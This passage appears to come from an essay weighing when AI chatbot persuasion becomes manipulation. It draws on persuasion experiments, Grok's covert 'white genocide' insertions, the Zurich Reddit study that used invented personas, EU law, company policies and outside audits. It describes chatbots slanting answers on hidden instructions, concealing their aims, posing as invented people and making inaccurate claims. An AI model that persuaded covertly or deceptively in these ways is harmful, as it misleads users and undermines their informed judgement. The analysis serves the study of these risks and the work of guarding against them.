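Tarsney deliberately judges deception by the listener's own considered view, rather than by the truth as a developer sees it. A system free to steer people towards justified beliefs might conceal real evidence of side effects to maintain confidence in vaccines. But Tarsney doesn't assume that people reason well, so some climate skeptics might remain skeptical after reading everything. Oddly, true evidence that moved such a person towards the scientific consensus would count as deceptive under his standard.

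Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can make influence wrong: it interferes with people's ability to decide for themselves, leads them into a mistake, treats them as less than equals, harms them, or comes from a persuader who lacks the standing to intervene. Influence with any of these features is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong unless something outweighs it. They argue that even rational persuasion can have these features.

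### Three conversations

If a skeptic asks a chatbot for evidence that humans cause climate change and gets a true and representative answer, that is about as innocent as influence can be. She chose the subject and the moment, so the chatbot is not intruding. Mitchell and Douglas contrast this kind of invitation with an acquaintance who presses her opinion on a woman deciding whether to end a pregnancy. The acquaintance may have excellent reasons, but it isn't her place to offer them.

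A true answer can still be selective. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a persuader who believes a claim with good reason but leaves out a true fact because the listener might wrongly take it as evidence against the claim. A chatbot might omit that some climate models have predicted too much warming, since a skeptic could easily give that fact too much weight. Any short answer has to leave things out, but omitting a fact for this reason denies the skeptic a judgement she was entitled to make. It is also risky, because if she finds the fact later, she has a reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

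In a separate article, Mitchell argues that targeting, or choosing which audience hears which reasons, can mislead people even if the persuader uses only rational persuasion. Mitchell and Douglas discuss a politician who talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, but avoids telling either group anything that would lose its votes. The climate chatbots that answered each person's own reservation did something better, because the listener decided what was relevant.

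The reward model in the *Levers* experiments is harder to defend. It selected the reply predicted to change the listener's mind most, whether or not that reply contained the best reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Klenk's view that a manipulator is someone who disregards whether their method reveals real reasons to the other person. On this view, choosing replies this way would be manipulative even if every reply were true. That is a demanding standard, which many advertisers would also fail, but it traces the problem to a decision that developers control.

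The chatbot in the second example makes more claims than anyone could check during the conversation. In the study of expert persuaders, the unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes, which works out to about one claim every 23 seconds. Checking them all at two minutes each would take over an hour.

Whether this is rational persuasion depends on what convinced the listener. If she was convinced by three of the 37 claims, and those three were true and relevant, she recognised good reasons and the other 34 did no harm. But she may have given in because the list was so long. A long list is some evidence of knowledge and effort when it comes from a person, but much weaker evidence when it comes from a chatbot, because the same model could produce a list of similar length for the other side.

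About 19% of claims across the *Levers* experiments were inaccurate. If errors were spread evenly and independently, a conversation with six claims would have a 72% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.81⁶). Any false claim that helped to persuade breaks the second condition, so many of these conversations were not clear cases of rational persuasion, although not all of them count as manipulation.

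Human advocates also exaggerate and overwhelm people. Tarsney thinks societies can tolerate this because people are roughly matched in ability and have learned to allow for one another's tricks. He argues that AI should meet stricter standards because both protections may fail against it. One such standard could limit how quickly and how much it writes. The AI that had to write like a human still matched coached debaters, so a limit would not prevent anyone from making their case.

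In the third conversation, the persuasion is covert. Someone asks about taxes, and the chatbot adds a sentence for or against universal basic income because a company told it to. If the sentence is true, whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Susser and colleagues would probably say it does, but Tarsney would not, provided it moved the user towards her own considered view. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts persuasion as rational only if its goals are transparent, and this chatbot's goal is hidden. Mitchell and Douglas's four conditions might all hold, but the user is still mistaken about why she is hearing the argument.

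That mistake seems enough to make the chatbot's covert persuasion wrong, because people weigh an argument differently when they know its purpose. In an experiment described below, people who knew what a chatbot was trying to do changed their views only half as much as people who didn't. Covert arguments have a weak effect in everyday use, which makes the wrong less serious, but users still can't choose how to weigh an argument in light of its purpose.

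The boundary between overt and covert persuasion is also less clear than it looks. In many of the openly persuasive experiments, the information prompt told the chatbot not to reveal its goal, though people in the basic income experiment had little trouble noticing it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is more worrying because it concludes that participants largely didn't notice the attempt to influence them. Its evidence is that they rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, but people can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it especially convincing.

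### Does it bypass people's judgement?

A persuasive chatbot that talks to millions of people raises several objections. The first has two premises:

1. Influence that bypasses people's judgement is wrong unless something important justifies it.
2. Chatbots persuade by bypassing people's judgement.

Most philosophers accept something like the first premise. The usual exceptions are extreme, such as an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A health agency might claim a similar exception during an epidemic, but it would have to explain why honest information was not enough.

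The best reply is to deny the second premise. Chatbots persuade largely with arguments and facts, while flattery and a warm manner add little. People who give up a conspiracy theory after reading evidence against it are using their judgement.

But this reply is weaker than it seems, because people are poor at telling a chatbot's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. A listener can think hard and still be unable to tell whether she is being misled. The objection could therefore do without the word "bypass". Some of the philosophers in the encyclopedia's survey think manipulation can make full use of someone's reasoning while preventing it from responding to good reasons. That description fits a chatbot told to win by any means, but mostly doesn't fit one that has to be accurate and to mention serious evidence against its position.

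### Does it concentrate power?

In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most powerful AI could decide political contests. Their warning depends on the assumptions that better systems win more support whatever the merits of the case, that only a few organisations own or can afford those systems, and that a democracy should not let influence depend on who has access to them. Tarsney adds that one party might gain an advantage by getting a new model a few months before its rival.

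The first premise has good support within experiments, where AI was more persuasive than champion debaters on issues the debaters had chosen. The second is doubtful, because AI also helps small groups persuade people. A small open model was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies. The researchers paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, while running the chatbot in the tuition experiments cost about 5 cents per conversation. At that price, a tenants' group that could never hire canvassers could afford to use a chatbot.

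Finding people willing to talk to a chatbot costs far more than running the model, so a campaign that can afford the model may still be unable to afford an audience. Cheap models therefore do little to weaken the position of anyone who already has people's attention, and the companies behind popular chatbots have more of it than any campaign. The objection that AI gives some groups unequal power to persuade still applies to these companies, though it is less about who can buy the best model than about who controls the chatbot that people already use.

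So far, the evidence that a company could quietly use AI to persuade people at scale is weak. Velez and colleagues argue that steering users has a commercial cost, because people who notice it may leave. That restraint depends on users having an alternative and caring more about bias than about a useful product.

### Does it impose one side?

A third objection is that a system used by much of the public should not push everyone towards one side of a question on which reasonable people disagree. If climate change and BLM are both such questions, it is wrong for a chatbot to move people towards support on either. The GPT-3 researchers treated movement towards support as a good outcome on both.

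Reasonable disagreement about whether humans cause climate change has largely ended among the people who study it, so giving both sides equal space would itself mislead people. Mitchell and Douglas cite an experiment in which participants learned that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, and also saw a petition disputing this signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. The two cancelled out, leaving participants' estimates of the consensus unchanged overall. A chatbot that balanced every strong fact with a weak one could have the same effect.

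The reply doesn't apply to BLM as a whole, because support for the movement depends partly on values. Suppose two people both rate their support at 50 out of 100. After seeing all the evidence and thinking it over, the first would settle at 30 and the second at 70. A chatbot that moves both to 60 with the same words has brought the second person closer to her considered view and taken the first further from his. On Tarsney's definition, it has deceived the first person.

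Both topics involve facts and values, though. A chatbot can correct factual mistakes about policing, and how much to spend on cutting emissions is partly a question of values, which the scientific consensus does not entitle a chatbot to decide for people. A better rule would let a chatbot argue for well-established facts within each topic, and on everything else have it set out the main positions unless the user asks for a case for one of them.

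Even under that rule, someone has to decide which facts are well established. The answer is fairly clear for most of the topics in these experiments, but a company that controls a chatbot could count other claims as well established because they serve its interests.

### Does it bear unequally on people?

The researchers who studied GPT-3 were mainly worried about fairness. They started from the premise that a conversational system should serve different groups comparably well, and found that GPT-3 served people without a bachelor's degree and people with unpopular opinions worse than others. When discussing Black Lives Matter, it gave both groups more statements of preference without reasons. The researchers note that people who think their views are unpopular tend to fall silent, and a dismissive chatbot could add to that.

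This would become an objection to persuasion if we add that both groups also changed their attitudes more on climate. They seem to have been influenced more while getting less explanation.

One reply is that a larger change of opinion is no burden if it corrects a mistake. It is also uncertain how much more these groups changed their opinions. Regression to the mean could explain much of the extra change among people with unpopular opinions, and the extra change among people without degrees was small on climate and undetectable on BLM. The researchers also point out that people who reject BLM may hold considerable power, so holding an unpopular opinion is not always a disadvantage.

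Newer evidence gives the objection some support. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead over human persuaders depended on any of 14 characteristics of the listener. Only the listener's initial attitude and knowledge of the issue clearly mattered. The lead was 7.0 percentage points on the attitude scale among people who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is modest, but people who know little about an issue have the most to gain from an accurate chatbot and are the least likely to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

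Unequal service is easier to establish than unequal persuasion, and it is a fair complaint whether or not the persuasion is also unequal. Someone who opposes BLM and asks a chatbot why others support it deserves reasons rather than a refusal to talk.

### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues mention conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and said it would publish the instructions in future.

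The Grok episode had several features that make influence wrong. Users had not asked about South Africa and couldn't see the instruction that made Grok bring it up. The claim was a conspiracy theory. Grok also had many users, so a single edit to its instructions could reach more people than a canvassing firm could.

It failed as persuasion because it was so clumsy. People noticed within hours because even questions about baseball led to answers about South African politics. An instruction to slant only the answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. It would have affected fewer conversations, but those users would have asked for the information and had no obvious reason to suspect the answer.

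### The University of Zurich's comments on Reddit

In the other case, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. The comments did not disclose that an AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the team first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

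The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI, so only an undisclosed test could measure the danger. They also said that a person had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could already do. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

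The researchers' defence has some merit. Experiments with paid volunteers do seem to give a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary use, and someone has to measure the difference. Users of ChangeMyView also ask for counterarguments, so the researchers weren't pushing arguments on people who didn't want them.

But those users had asked for arguments from people, and inventing identities went further than leaving out an AI label. When a Black man says he opposes BLM because of his own experience, a reader may reasonably treat that as evidence about the movement, but this man did not exist, so the reader had no such evidence. This is deception by the traditional definition, and checking the comments for harmful content would not have prevented it.

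The need for secrecy also looks weaker now. Velez and colleagues ran a long field experiment in which participants had agreed to take part and knew they might see persuasive material, but not its topic or timing. That knowledge may have made them more guarded than Reddit users. This is a real scientific drawback, but it is still better than using thousands of people's discussions without asking them.

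### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The harm condition excludes most of the conversations in this research from the ban. A chatbot that tricked an elderly man out of his savings could well be covered. One that covertly moved his opinion of basic income by a point probably would not be, because nobody could show significant harm. Grok's remarks about South Africa would be hard to bring under the ban for the same reason. Giving people true climate evidence when they ask for it is plainly lawful.

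The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies while companies are developing and releasing models. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, developers should assess and reduce four risks, including harmful manipulation. Releasing a highly manipulative model without testing it could breach the code. The code doesn't cover a campaign that uses an ordinary model to argue for its policy, or the small models that persuaded people well in the *Levers* experiments.

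A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label identifying them as political and naming their sponsors. It does not cover AI chatbots, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026).

### Labels and stated intentions

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this disclosure would reduce persuasion. In the last week of July, 1,500 British adults talked for two to six turns with a recent OpenAI model about one of 60 policy issues on which chatbots had previously been fairly persuasive. The chatbot presented itself as outreach from a campaign. Its instructions were the same for everyone, and only the notice on the screen varied.

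| Notice shown to participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points, 0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

No participants had a control conversation, so each shift may include a little drift, but the differences between the groups are reliable. The label made practically no difference, and the results rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, since 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information. Even without a label, 98% or more knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabeled group falsely remembered seeing one.

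Stating the aim halved the effect. People mentally argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, although they were not significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

This comes close to testing an idea Tarsney had proposed two years earlier. He wanted AI-generated content to include the name of the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. He called the prompt requirement a "what prompt?" law, and the participants who saw the chatbot's instructions got roughly the disclosure it would require.

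The size of the benefit is uncertain. The notice revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to hide that aim. Those orders are alarming, and revealing them may account for much of the drop in persuasion. A campaign that told people "this chatbot will try to persuade you" would have no such orders to reveal, so its notice might reduce persuasion by less. The effect may also wear off as people get used to the notices.

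It is also unclear whether the notice improved people's judgement. They may have become better at rejecting weak arguments, or they may have discounted good and bad ones alike. If a health agency's chatbot gives accurate evidence about a vaccine, a notice that halves its effect could leave people worse informed. To test this, researchers would need questions with known answers and chatbots that are only sometimes right.

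An identity label could still matter where people don't already know they are dealing with an AI. It would have revealed that the Zurich comments were AI-generated, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results don't apply to AI-generated posts in social media feeds. A label would not have helped with Grok, whose users knew they were talking to an AI. A law requiring companies to publish their chatbots' instructions would have revealed the change to Grok's instructions if the company had reported it honestly, so someone needs the power to check such disclosures.

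### What AI companies restrain

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The company said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can stop a campaign or influence operation that OpenAI identifies from its users' accounts, but the framework no longer holds back a model for being very persuasive.

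Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. That threshold might cover a model that could talk large numbers of people into financial ruin, but not one that is somewhat better than an advertisement at changing views on the minimum wage.

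Anthropic has relied more on rules for the model's own conduct. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to treat any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. If Claude follows this, it should refuse to slip covert arguments into a conversation. It can still advocate openly, because the constitution doesn't treat a persuasive essay written on request as dishonest.

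None of these rules stopped models from arguing for ordinary political positions. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to persuade in 100% of the conversations. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the positions were mainstream, and a model that refused to argue for a higher or lower minimum wage couldn't help students or campaigners who need those arguments. But it means refusals currently protect people only from certain kinds of content, such as the conspiracy theories that GPT-5.2 often argued against, and not from persuasion in general.

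Company rules also work only while the company controls the model. Tarsney notes that a company can keep records of what its models write and cut off customers who break the rules. Once people can download a powerful model and run it themselves, nobody can do that.

### Checking from outside

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether the answers had become more political. This would probably have caught Grok even if nobody had complained. It would also work better against a company trying to shift opinion across many issues than against one pushing a single policy.

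An auditor who always asks as the same neutral user would miss a chatbot that slants its answers only for certain people. One way to detect this is to pose as users with different outlooks, as Global Witness did with two users in its test. Audits of public chatbots would still miss a campaign's private chatbot, because only the campaign and the people who talk to the chatbot can see those conversations.

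Tarsney proposes protecting listeners with a second AI that reads what the first one writes and adds missing context. It could help most with the chatbot that makes a new claim every 23 seconds, since software can check claims at that speed and a person can't. But whoever trained the second AI would gain influence too. Tarsney would want strong assurance that it was neutral before accepting a law that required its use. One way to provide that assurance would be to train it on feedback from a random sample of the population.

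Tarsney also describes a more direct test of whether a model misleads people. Researchers would record what people believe at the start, after talking to the model, and after studying all the evidence at length. Persuasion experiments already measure the first two. The third takes so much work that he estimates evaluating a single model this way would require thousands of hours of human labor. That is too much for every new version, but the largest persuasion experiments have already recruited tens of thousands of people, so testing a few widely used chatbots seems possible.
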